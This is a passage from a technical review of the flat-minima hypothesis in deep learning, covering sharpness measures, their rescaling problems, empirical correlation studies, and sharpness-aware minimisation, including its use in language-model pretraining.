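The hypothesis became prominent through Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), who wanted to know why large batches often lead to worse test accuracy. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, they trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training data, with five random starts each. Their measure of sharpness is the largest rise in the loss, as a percentage of one plus the loss, when each weight wᵢ may move by up to 0.001(|wᵢ| + 1). An approximate search over these movements gave the following means:

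| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness measure, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 98.0% / 97.8% | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected | TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% / 59.5% | 1.4 / 311 |
| AlexNet type | CIFAR-10 | 80.0% / 77.3% | 28.6 / 707 |
| VGG type | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% / 87.3% | 8.7 / 925 |
| AlexNet type | CIFAR-100 | 49.6% / 46.5% | 29.9 / 259 |
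| VGG type | CIFAR-100 | 63.1% / 57.8% | 12.8 / 422 |

In all six cases the large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate. Larger increases in sharpness did not reliably come with larger drops in accuracy. On MNIST, the sharpness measure was 167 times as high and accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower, while on CIFAR-100 the measure was 9 times as high and accuracy was 3.1 points lower. However, the tasks vary too much in difficulty for this comparison to be strong evidence.

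Keskar and colleagues also trained with small batches for between 1 and 100 passes through the data, then switched to large ones. The solutions stayed sharp and inaccurate if the switch came early, but became flatter and more accurate if it came late enough. The experiment shows that a large-batch method can end at a good solution if it starts near one, but it cannot show whether flatness or accuracy mattered, because the two changed together.

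Their attempts to improve large-batch training show more clearly that accuracy can improve while solutions stay sharp. Training on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images brought large-batch accuracy within 1.6 points of small-batch accuracy on all four image tasks, and above it on two. The sharpness measure fell but stayed between about 100 and 470, still 3 to 54 times the small-batch values in the table. Another method, which takes several steps on each batch while penalising movement of the weights, raised accuracy on TIMIT from 59.5% to 61.9%, but the sharpness measure tripled.

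Others disputed that large batches themselves cause worse generalisation. Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass through the data, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) argues that this accounts for the lost accuracy. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adjusting the number of updates can eliminate the drop in accuracy. It also reports that ImageNet training scaled to batches of 8,192 images without losing accuracy, using warm-up and a step size scaled to the batch. Flatness could still matter if these better-tuned runs also end in flatter regions.

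### One function, many values of sharpness

A more basic problem is that different weights can give the same function but different sharpness, so sharpness alone cannot determine how well a function generalises. In the two-weight network with loss L = ½(xy − 1)², the function depends only on the product xy, so the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make the same prediction for every input. The sharpness at a minimum is x² + y², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second.

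Dinh and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks in general. Multiplying the weights of one layer by α > 0 and dividing those of the next by α leaves the function unchanged. In the Hessian, it divides the entries for pairs of weights in the first layer by α², multiplies those for pairs in the second by α², and leaves the mixed entries unchanged. In the two-weight example, all four entries of the Hessian are 1 at (1, 1). Rescaling with α = 10 moves the weights to (10, 0.1) and changes the diagonal entries to 0.01 and 100. Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has equivalents that are as sharp as one likes. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

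Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. In the two-weight model, the region where the loss stays below some small ε is a strip of infinite area along the curve xy = 1, so every minimum is equally flat by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition. A simplified version of Keskar and colleagues' measure takes the largest loss within a distance of 0.1 of the minimum, which is about 0.011 for (1, 1) and 0.5 for (10, 0.1).

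The objection shows that sharp solutions can generalise well, but sharpness may still be informative about the solutions that training reaches. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, call the rescaled networks artificial because SGD would probably never reach them. The two-weight model supports this, since gradient flow from small weights ends close to (1, 1) and gradient descent cannot settle at (10, 0.1) with a step size above 0.02.

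PAC-Bayes bounds partly address the objection by combining curvature with the size of the weights. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that simple rescalings often reduce one of these while increasing the other. The combination is more robust to rescaling but still not invariant. In the two-weight model, the squared length of the weights at a minimum equals the sharpness, so moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises both about fiftyfold.

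### Measures that do not change under rescaling

Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. For small perturbations around a minimum, its worst-case version is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries

|wᵢ| Hᵢⱼ |wⱼ|

At (10, 0.1), the diagonal entries of this matrix are 100 × 0.01 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1, and both off-diagonal entries are 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1. The matrix is the same at (1, 1), so its largest eigenvalue is 2 at both points. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, prove that rescaling individual weights never changes adaptive sharpness if it leaves the network's function unchanged.

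With the cross-entropy loss, adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident the network is. For a classifier with one weight w and one training example with input 1 and label +1, adaptive sharpness is proportional to w²p(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. Doubling w from 5 to 10 reduces this expression from 0.166 to 0.0045 without changing the predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the network's class scores by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of their overall scale.

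Transformers have symmetries that go beyond rescaling. An attention layer compares tokens using the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. The replacement mixes weights with one another, which can change adaptive sharpness. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) treats all weight settings related by a symmetry as a single point and measures sharpness in the space of these points. A first-order approximation of this measure gives the existing forms of adaptive sharpness.

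*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses the symmetries of small networks, including the freedom to reorder hidden units, to separate the curvature of the predictor itself from curvature that comes only from how the weights represent it. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures distance with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much a small change in the weights alters the network's predicted probabilities. The resulting sharpness is unchanged by smooth reparametrisations that preserve the function.

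Flatness can therefore be defined as a property of the learned function, but there are several ways to do this, and they can rank solutions differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with diagonal linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (½, ½, ½, ½) have a sum of 2 and a maximum of ½, so the first solution is flatter by the average-case measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure.

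Which ranking is useful depends on the data. A small sum suggests good generalisation if only a few inputs matter, and a small maximum suggests it if all of them matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. A suitable average-case measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, while the average-case and worst-case measures could even be inversely related. No single definition of flatness can therefore suit every dataset.

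### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues carried out the first large test. They varied seven hyperparameters, with three settings each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. With repetitions and a second dataset, the total exceeded 10,000. They compared 40 measures with the generalisation gap. They stopped training at a fixed cross-entropy of 0.01 so that differences in training loss would not affect the comparison.

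Their sharpness measures rest on the largest perturbation of the weights that keeps training error at or below 10%. The original version perturbs all weights equally, and the magnitude-aware version takes account of their size. To score a measure, Jiang and colleagues used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. They calculated it over all pairs and also over networks that differed in only one hyperparameter:

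| Hyperparameter varied | τ, original sharpness | τ, magnitude-aware sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Step size | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| All at once | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Sharpness-based measures did best overall. The magnitude-aware measure ranked 74% of pairs correctly, which corresponds to a τ of 0.48. Some of this success is weak evidence about flatness, because a hypothetical measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and at random when depths matched, would have reached 0.36. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reversed the sign of the correlation for the original measure.

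The averages also hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures, derived from those of Jiang and colleagues, in many separate experimental settings. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Several were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, but none was reliable on both SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

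*Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) reported an early counterexample, using the Hessian's largest eigenvalue as the measure of sharpness. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 was sharper with larger batches, as Keskar and colleagues would predict. But networks trained with added regularisation tended to be sharper and to generalise better than those trained without it.

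### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness does better on modern networks. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, from a weak one, that the flattest models at least generalise well. They found support for neither:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
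- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, sharpness did not identify those with the lowest ImageNet error after fine-tuning. On altered or unusual images, flatter models did worse.
- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds but otherwise identical settings, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one test of unusual sentences, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

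The BERT result is the cleanest because no hyperparameter varied. It is more informative about unusual sentences than ordinary ones, because all the copies performed almost equally well on ordinary sentences.

To test whether large datasets or incomplete training were responsible, they trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalised the class scores. Vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation. The earlier positive results therefore depended partly on which networks the researchers compared.

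Da Silva and colleagues attribute the failure on transformers to the measure of sharpness. Once they removed the symmetries of attention and included higher-order terms, they found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation for both text and image classification. This is the best current evidence that the failure can be overcome, but it does not resolve the difficulty with diagonal linear networks, where invariant measures disagree and the data determine which one is useful.

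*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that ordinary sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, does not reliably predict how well GPT-2 generalises. Under AdamW, sharper models had a strong tendency towards smaller gaps between training and test loss. The paper's own measure, which reflects the training dynamics, predicted generalisation better. The result is evidence against using the largest eigenvalue as a predictor, but not against using measures that correct for symmetry.

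The Fisher-based measure predicted generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across batch sizes, step sizes and optimisers. On CIFAR-10, however, the relationship was not monotone across all step sizes, and *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* suggests that the measure works best when training has reached a minimum. This seriously limits its use for large networks, because training for many of them stops well before that point.

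### Correlation within one optimiser

Čović and colleagues tested the hypothesis separately for SGD, Adam and Muon. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 64 runs per optimiser at the best settings they had found. At a fixed step size, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap within each optimiser, with coefficients from 0.45 to 0.69, compared with 0.27 to 0.49 for ordinary sharpness. Adaptive sharpness therefore explains about 20% to 48% of the variance in the gap, depending on the optimiser.

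The averages tell a different story. In this table, Muon is a version that rescales each weight matrix to a fixed size before the update, adaptive sharpness is in units of 0.01, and the gap is in percentage points:

| Optimiser | Fixed step size: sharpness | Fixed step size: gap | Decaying step size: sharpness | Decaying step size: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 2.06 | 7 | 0.32 | 6 |
| Adam | 1.93 | 4 | 0.56 | 7 |
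| Muon | 0.82 | 7 | 0.71 | 6 |

At a fixed step size, Muon's solutions had less than half the adaptive sharpness of Adam's but a larger generalisation gap. With a decaying step size, SGD found the flattest solutions and Muon the sharpest, but their generalisation gaps were the same.

These findings are compatible, because a correlation within one optimiser describes how its runs vary around their own average. Suppose the gap is roughly a + bS, where S is the adaptive sharpness. The correlation is evidence that b is positive, but comparing two optimisers by their sharpness also requires a to be the same for both, and the averages suggest it is not. Optimisers may differ in which features they learn or how they scale the weights, and either difference could shift a. Čović and colleagues conclude that adaptive sharpness does not fully remove the effects of parametrisation.

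The correlation disappeared when the step size decayed. One likely reason is that SGD's gap then varied much less, with its standard deviation falling from 5.1 percentage points to 0.3. At a fixed step size, the weights keep fluctuating until the last step, so some of the correlation may reflect where in these fluctuations each run happened to stop rather than a lasting difference between solutions.

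### Whether flatness is the cause

Even a reliable correlation between sharpness and generalisation could have a common cause. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a hyperparameter that improves generalisation by lowering sharpness from one that affects both separately. In the second case, sharpness should give no further information about generalisation once the hyperparameter is known. They tested this by holding up to two hyperparameters fixed at a time. In the least favourable case, the magnitude-aware measure still removed about 5% of the uncertainty about which of two networks had the smaller generalisation gap, and the original measure about 2%. The remaining association could reflect a small causal effect of sharpness, but it could also be due to the other five hyperparameters.

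Kaur and colleagues changed the training procedure directly and recorded how sharpness and test accuracy responded. They used a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, except in the dropout experiments, which used a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST. They trained every network to 99% training accuracy:

| Change | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger step size, batch of 100 | Falls | Rises |
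| Larger step size, batch of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Larger step and batch size in proportion, small batches | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Dropout raised to 0.2 | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Dropout raised far above 0.2 | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added, large step size | Mostly stays the same | Rises |

The first row fits the idea that flatness causes better generalisation, but the others show why that row alone is not enough to establish this. Some small-batch and large-batch runs also ended with similar sharpness but clearly different accuracy.

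The edge of stability explains much of this pattern. With large batches, the sharpness settles near 2/η whether or not the network uses batch normalisation, so it mainly reflects the step size. Two architectures trained this way with the same η therefore end up with similar sharpness, even if they generalise very differently.

These experiments rule out the idea that lowering the largest eigenvalue is enough to improve generalisation. Lowering it could still have an effect, which the experiments can't isolate because each change also affects other things. Very high dropout, for instance, may remove so much information during training that any benefit of flatness is lost. Kaur and colleagues limit their conclusion to the largest eigenvalue, and PAC-Bayes bounds give more reason to expect an effect from the trace than from the largest eigenvalue.

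The step size is the best-supported common cause of differences in sharpness and generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a larger step size lowers adaptive sharpness in both ResNets and vision transformers. It often improves generalisation too when a ResNet is trained from random weights, so flatness correlates with better generalisation in that setting. But when CLIP is fine-tuned from pre-trained weights, large steps damage features that help with unusual images, so flatter solutions tend to do worse on those images.

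The size of the weights is another candidate. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, bound the sharpness of a three-layer network by

μ + √(D − 1) · s

where D is the number of weights, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The bound depends on the size of the weights, the width of the hidden layer and how similar the training examples are to one another. Each of these could affect generalisation without going through curvature.

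### Whether optimisers succeed by finding flat regions

Optimisers avoid sharp regions because large steps make them unstable, and small batches lead to even lower sharpness. But stability depends only on the training loss, so avoiding sharp regions need not lead to functions that work well on new data. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, large-batch training with a larger step size reached flatter solutions without generalising better.

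*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* offers a version of the claim that avoids this counterexample. Under its assumptions about gradient noise, SGD that runs long enough is exponentially more likely to be near a minimum that is flat by the Fisher-based measure. The sharpness SGD reaches should then depend on η/B, the ratio of step size to batch size, and measurements on MNIST confirmed this. When Kaur and colleagues kept this ratio fixed, test accuracy stayed about the same while the largest eigenvalue changed. A measure that depends only on η/B would also have stayed the same. But η/B also sets the strength of the gradient noise, which could improve generalisation in some other way, so the agreement does not show that flatness is responsible.

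*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* derives guarantees for an ideal learner that fits the data while keeping both sharpness and weight size low. It assumes such a learner and does not prove that training behaves like one.

Fine-tuning also shows that a solution that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. In the OLMo-2 experiments of Kalra and colleagues, GSM8K scores improved when the model left the region where its loss on web text was low, but MMLU scores were better inside that region.

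The most direct test for a causal effect is to train a network with an added objective that favours flatness and see whether it generalises better. Jiang and colleagues warn that a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the added objective might make the loss harder to minimise, or ordinary training might already provide the same benefit.

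## Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to have a low loss throughout a small region around its weights, and not just at the weights themselves. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. They start from a bound which says that, with high probability and under technical conditions, the test loss is at most

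max L(w + ε) over all ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ²

Here ε is a change to the weights, and ρ is the radius of the region. SAM minimises the first term and uses ordinary weight decay in place of the second. When the centre of the region is a minimum of the loss, the highest loss in the region exceeds the loss at the centre by about ½ρ²S, where S is the sharpness.

Finding the worst point exactly would take too much computation, so each update approximates it:

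1. Compute the gradient of the minibatch loss at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ in the direction of this gradient. To first order, this leads to the highest loss in the region.
3. Compute the gradient of the same minibatch's loss at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

In one line, the update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ + ρ∇L(wₜ)/‖∇L(wₜ)‖)

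Computing two gradients roughly doubles the computation per step. The exact gradient of the loss at the uphill point contains a further term, because that point moves when w does. Foret and colleagues left this term out to save computation. In a first experiment, including it made the results worse.

Because SAM uses a fixed radius, its effect depends on the scale of the weights, as *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues proposed an adaptive version that reduces this dependence by letting larger weights move further, as adaptive sharpness does.

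### The original results

On CIFAR, Foret and colleagues allowed for the extra cost by giving ordinary training up to twice as many passes through the data and reporting its best result. Some of their test errors were:

| Network | Data | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
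| ResNet-152, best training length | ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |

Several of these results were records at the time. The gain was small for the PyramidNet in the table, which already used ShakeDrop and strong data augmentation to prevent overfitting. Without either, SAM cut the same architecture's error on CIFAR-100 from 19.7% to 14.6%.

On ImageNet, the benefit of SAM depended on the length of training. For a ResNet-50, 100 passes with SAM gave an error of 22.5%, slightly worse than the 22.3% from 200 ordinary passes, which took about the same amount of computation. Ordinary training then stopped improving, while SAM reached 20.9% after 400 passes.

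SAM's largest gains came when training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a ResNet-32 reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. The best method designed for noisy labels reached 81.0%.

SAM also lowered the curvature. In a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the sharpness at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM.

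### A lower stability threshold

Agarwala and Dauphin (2023), in *SAM operates far from home*, explain part of this drop by a change in the stability threshold. They study a version without normalisation, which moves uphill by ρ∇L instead of by a fixed distance. On a quadratic with curvature λ, the uphill point is (1 + ρλ)x, so one update takes x to

(1 − ηλ(1 + ρλ))x

This version is stable only while λ(1 + ρλ) is below 2/η. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the limit on λ falls from 20 to about 12.4.

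They tested the prediction with full-batch training of a fully connected network on two classes of CIFAR-10, at η = 0.004 and ρ = 0.01. The formula lowers the threshold from 500 to about 179, and the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel settled close to the predicted level. In a randomly generated second-order regression model, however, SAM did not reduce the largest eigenvalues when the step size was small, because the error it acts on along the sharpest directions vanished early. With larger steps, the eigenvalues settled at the modified threshold, so instability was the main control on curvature in this model.

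The threshold also predicted the sharpness well in a WideResNet-28-10 trained with minibatches on all of CIFAR-10. The quantity ηλ(1 + ρλ), where λ is now the sharpness, stayed near or slightly above 2 for larger values of ρ. When Agarwala and Dauphin switched SAM on or off after 2,500 steps, the sharpness quickly moved to the level for the method then in use. This is causal evidence that SAM shifts the level at which the sharpness settles.

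### The lasting oscillation

The usual, normalised version of SAM behaves differently near a minimum, because its uphill move has length ρ however small the gradient is. On the loss ½λx² with x > 0, the second gradient comes from x + ρ, and the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηλ(xₜ + ρ)

A steady oscillation requires xₜ₊₁ = −xₜ. Writing q for its size and solving gives

q = ηλρ/(2 − ηλ)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, q is 0.0026 at a curvature of 1, 0.05 at 10 and 0.95 at 19. Near this oscillation, each step multiplies any deviation from the size q by ηλ − 1, so the oscillation is stable for every curvature below 2/η. Normalised SAM therefore diverges on a quadratic only where gradient descent would, but it never settles at the minimum.

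With many weights, the oscillation ends up along the sharpest direction. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022) prove this in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* for almost every starting point, provided that the largest curvature λ is unique and η is below 1/(2λ). Each step multiplies the component along an eigenvector with curvature λᵢ by

1 − ηλᵢ − ηρλᵢ²/‖∇L‖

The last term grows with the square of the curvature. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 20 and 1, with η = 0.02 and ρ = 0.05. If the weights oscillate along the flat direction, a single step enlarges any tiny component along the sharp direction about 790-fold. If they oscillate along the sharp direction, the flat component shrinks by 2.4% per step.

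On a loss whose curvature varies, the oscillation causes a drift towards flatter regions by the same route as self-stabilisation. There, a displacement q along the top eigenvector adds −½ηq²∇S to the update. SAM takes its gradient a further distance ρ up the valley wall, so the term becomes

−½η(q + ρ)²∇S

where q + ρ = 2ρ/(2 − ηS). Bartlett and colleagues derive this term along with bounds on the remaining error.

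Gradient descent stops drifting once it settles at a stable minimum, whereas SAM keeps drifting towards flatter minima. In the two-weight model with loss ½(xy − 1)², gradient descent at η = 0.1 could stay at a minimum with sharpness 2.83, which is far below the stability threshold of 2/η = 20. From there, SAM should drift along the curve of minima towards x = y = 1, where the sharpness is 2.

### A threshold that depends on the gradient

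In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, Long and Bartlett (2023) ask when a step of normalised SAM is certain to lower the loss on a convex quadratic. With g for the length of the gradient, the sharpness must be below

(g/(2ρ)) · (√(1 + 8ρ/(ηg)) − 1)

They call this limit the SAM-edge. At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, it is 19.8 for g = 100, 12.4 for g = 1 and 1.9 for g = 0.01. The value at g = 1 matches the threshold without normalisation, because both versions then move uphill by the same distance. As the gradient shrinks during training, the limit falls towards zero.

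Long and Bartlett compared the SAM-edge with the measured sharpness for three networks: a fully connected network on MNIST, a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a six-layer Transformer trained to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays character by character. They used full-batch gradients for the two image networks and minibatches for the Transformer. The sharpness followed the SAM-edge closely on the images and fairly well on the text. With ρ = 0.1, the sharpness on MNIST was about a tenth of its value under gradient descent, and on CIFAR-10 it was several orders of magnitude below 2/η.

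The sharpness was already low while the training loss was still high, so SAM moves towards flatter regions while it is still fitting the data. On CIFAR-10 at the larger step sizes, its solutions were flatter than those of gradient descent and also had a lower training loss.

The close match with the SAM-edge is weaker evidence that SAM finds flatter regions than its much lower sharpness compared with gradient descent. In the steady oscillation at curvature 10, the gradient has length λq = 0.5, and the formula gives a limit of exactly 10. The limit also equals the curvature at any other curvature below 2/η. A quadratic's curvature is fixed, so here the limit has fallen to the curvature without SAM reducing it. A match may therefore show only that the weights are oscillating along the top eigenvector.

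### Which sharpness SAM reduces

The derivation of SAM involves several measures of curvature that can favour different solutions. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) compare them in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* for very small ρ, among minima that form a continuous set. Penalising the worst loss within the radius favours the smallest top eigenvalue. Penalising the average loss at distance ρ favours the smallest trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. Penalising the loss at the uphill point, which is the approximation SAM uses, favours the minimum whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is lowest, because the weights can sit slightly to one side of the minimum in its flattest direction, so that the uphill step follows a direction of low curvature.

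Three minima with two non-zero curvatures each show the difference:

| Curvatures | Largest | Sum | Smallest | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 7 | 13 | 6 | Worst loss in the region |
| 8 and 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 | Average loss at distance ρ |
| 10 and 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | Loss at the uphill point |

SAM only approximates the gradient of the loss at the uphill point, because it leaves out the term for how that point moves as the weights change. Wen, Ma and Li prove that full-batch SAM still reduces the top eigenvalue, as its inventors intended, because the oscillation lines the gradient up with the top eigenvector. The proof assumes that the top eigenvalue is unique and that η, ρ and ρ/η are small. SAM first approaches the set of minima in about ln(1/ρ)/η steps, then drifts along it over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ²). At η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, ln(1/ρ)/η is about 30 and 1/(ηρ²)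 is 4,000.

With a batch size of one, they prove that SAM reduces the trace of the Hessian. For a network with a single output that fits every example, each example's Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. The average of these eigenvalues over all examples is therefore the trace of the full Hessian. Suppose there are two examples, one with curvature 16 in one direction and the other with curvature 4 in a perpendicular direction. The full Hessian has eigenvalues 8 and 2, while the average of the two examples' top eigenvalues is 10, the trace of the full Hessian.

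Practical training lies between these two cases. Foret and colleagues split each minibatch into groups of m examples and made a separate uphill move for each group. In a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy. Sharpness measured over smaller groups also predicted the generalisation gap better. Using small groups penalises curvature in the loss on individual examples or small batches, even if that curvature averages out over the dataset.

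Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered a possible explanation in 2022. According to Wen, Ma and Li, they showed for a simple model that the version without normalisation has a stronger regularising effect at batch size one than with the full batch. Agarwala and Dauphin find a similar effect at the first step of their regression model. Sampling adds a second term that pushes the curvature down, and this term can stay large after the error along the sharpest direction has shrunk. Neither result shows which measure of curvature matters for test accuracy at ordinary batch sizes. The alignment that Wen, Ma and Li rely on in their proofs also need not hold at those sizes.

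### Whether flatness explains the gains

SAM lowers curvature and often improves test accuracy, but the lower curvature may not be what causes the improvement. Agarwala and Dauphin trained a network with SAM for only the first 2,500 steps, then switched to ordinary SGD. Sharpness soon rose to the level seen with SGD alone, yet the network still generalised better than one trained with SGD throughout, so low sharpness at the end of training cannot account for the whole benefit. Using SAM only later, or throughout, helped more. They conclude that the entire training path matters, though their evidence comes from one architecture and dataset.

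SAM also changes how much each example influences training. In a linear classifier with the logistic loss and a batch size of one, the uphill move lowers the example's margin by ρ‖x‖, where x is the input. The size of the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the labelled class. If ρ‖x‖ = 1, this factor rises from 0.12 to 0.27 for an example with margin 2, but only from 0.88 to 0.95 for one with margin −2. Examples that the classifier already fits therefore gain influence relative to those it gets wrong. When many labels are wrong, this could slow memorisation of those labels, whether or not the final solution is flat.

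Some evidence suggests that SAM also changes the features a network learns. Andriushchenko and others reported in 2023 that SAM leads to low-rank features, meaning a layer's responses to different inputs vary in fewer directions. Agarwala and Dauphin also mention earlier signs that SAM makes networks sparser. Simpler features could be a result of lower curvature, a separate cause of better accuracy, or a side effect that does not improve it.

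A small example shows that the flattest solution can be the wrong one. A network with output u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ is trained on a single data point with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. If the true function is ½x₁ + ½x₂, the label is 1.5. Weights that represent the true function have a sharpness of at least 5. The function 1.5x₁ also fits the data point and can have a sharpness of 3, the lowest possible for a solution that fits. However, its mean squared error is 1.25 on new inputs that are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Changing the batch size would not help, because with only one data point the trace of the Hessian equals the sharpness. Minimising sharpness would have found the true function if it had been 1.5x₁.

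Wen, Li and Ma argued in a 2023 paper that reducing sharpness is not the only way sharpness minimisation algorithms improve generalisation.

Flatness could explain some results that seem to count against it. In the first experiment, SAM did worse with a more exact gradient of its own objective. But in the analysis of Wen, Ma and Li, the more exact gradient would favour a low smallest eigenvalue, while the cruder one lowers the largest. The advantage of small groups could mean that the trace, or the curvature of individual examples, is a better measure than the top eigenvalue. Flatness could then also explain the switching experiment, if early SAM had a lasting effect on one of those other measures. Agarwala and Dauphin tracked only the largest eigenvalue after the switch, so their data cannot test this.

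The evidence that flatness causes the improvement is therefore still incomplete. Bartlett and colleagues call the relationship between wide minima and performance on new data the most important open problem raised by their work. A decisive experiment would have to change the curvature without changing which examples and features dominate training.

### SAM in language-model training

For language models, SAM has remained a specialised tool. The developers of OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLaMA-3 used AdamW, and SAM doubles the computation in each step, which is a serious drawback in a long pre-training run. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) make a case for SAM based on how much of a model's ability survives later changes to its weights. Their case does not depend on better results straight after pre-training.

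If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and the gradient of the pre-training loss is close to zero, that loss rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ

The reason to want flatness is much more direct for fine-tuning than for test accuracy, because fine-tuning actually moves the weights. Near a minimum of the pretraining loss, this movement raises that loss by about half the squared distance moved times the curvature in that direction.

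Watts and colleagues pre-trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five datasets. For a model with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 if the model had been pre-trained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pre-trained with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models had a similar or higher loss. They also forgot less than AdamW models with the same pre-training loss, so SAM's similarity to a shorter training run does not fully explain its benefit.

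To limit the extra computation, they used SAM only while the step size was decaying, which was 10% of training in the small models. This increased computation by about 10% and kept much of the benefit. They then used SAM in the same way on OLMo-2 1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, during 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Its average benchmark score afterwards was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for the standard recipe. After further training on mathematical problems from MetaMath, the model trained with SAM lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the model trained with the standard recipe. It lost 22% less after training on a second mathematics dataset and 35% less after training on instruction-following data. The paper's results for music data are inconsistent, with an improvement reported in one place and none in another.

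SAM also made the 1-billion-parameter model more robust to quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. With 4-bit weights, the SAM-trained model lost 40% less benchmark performance than the standard model.

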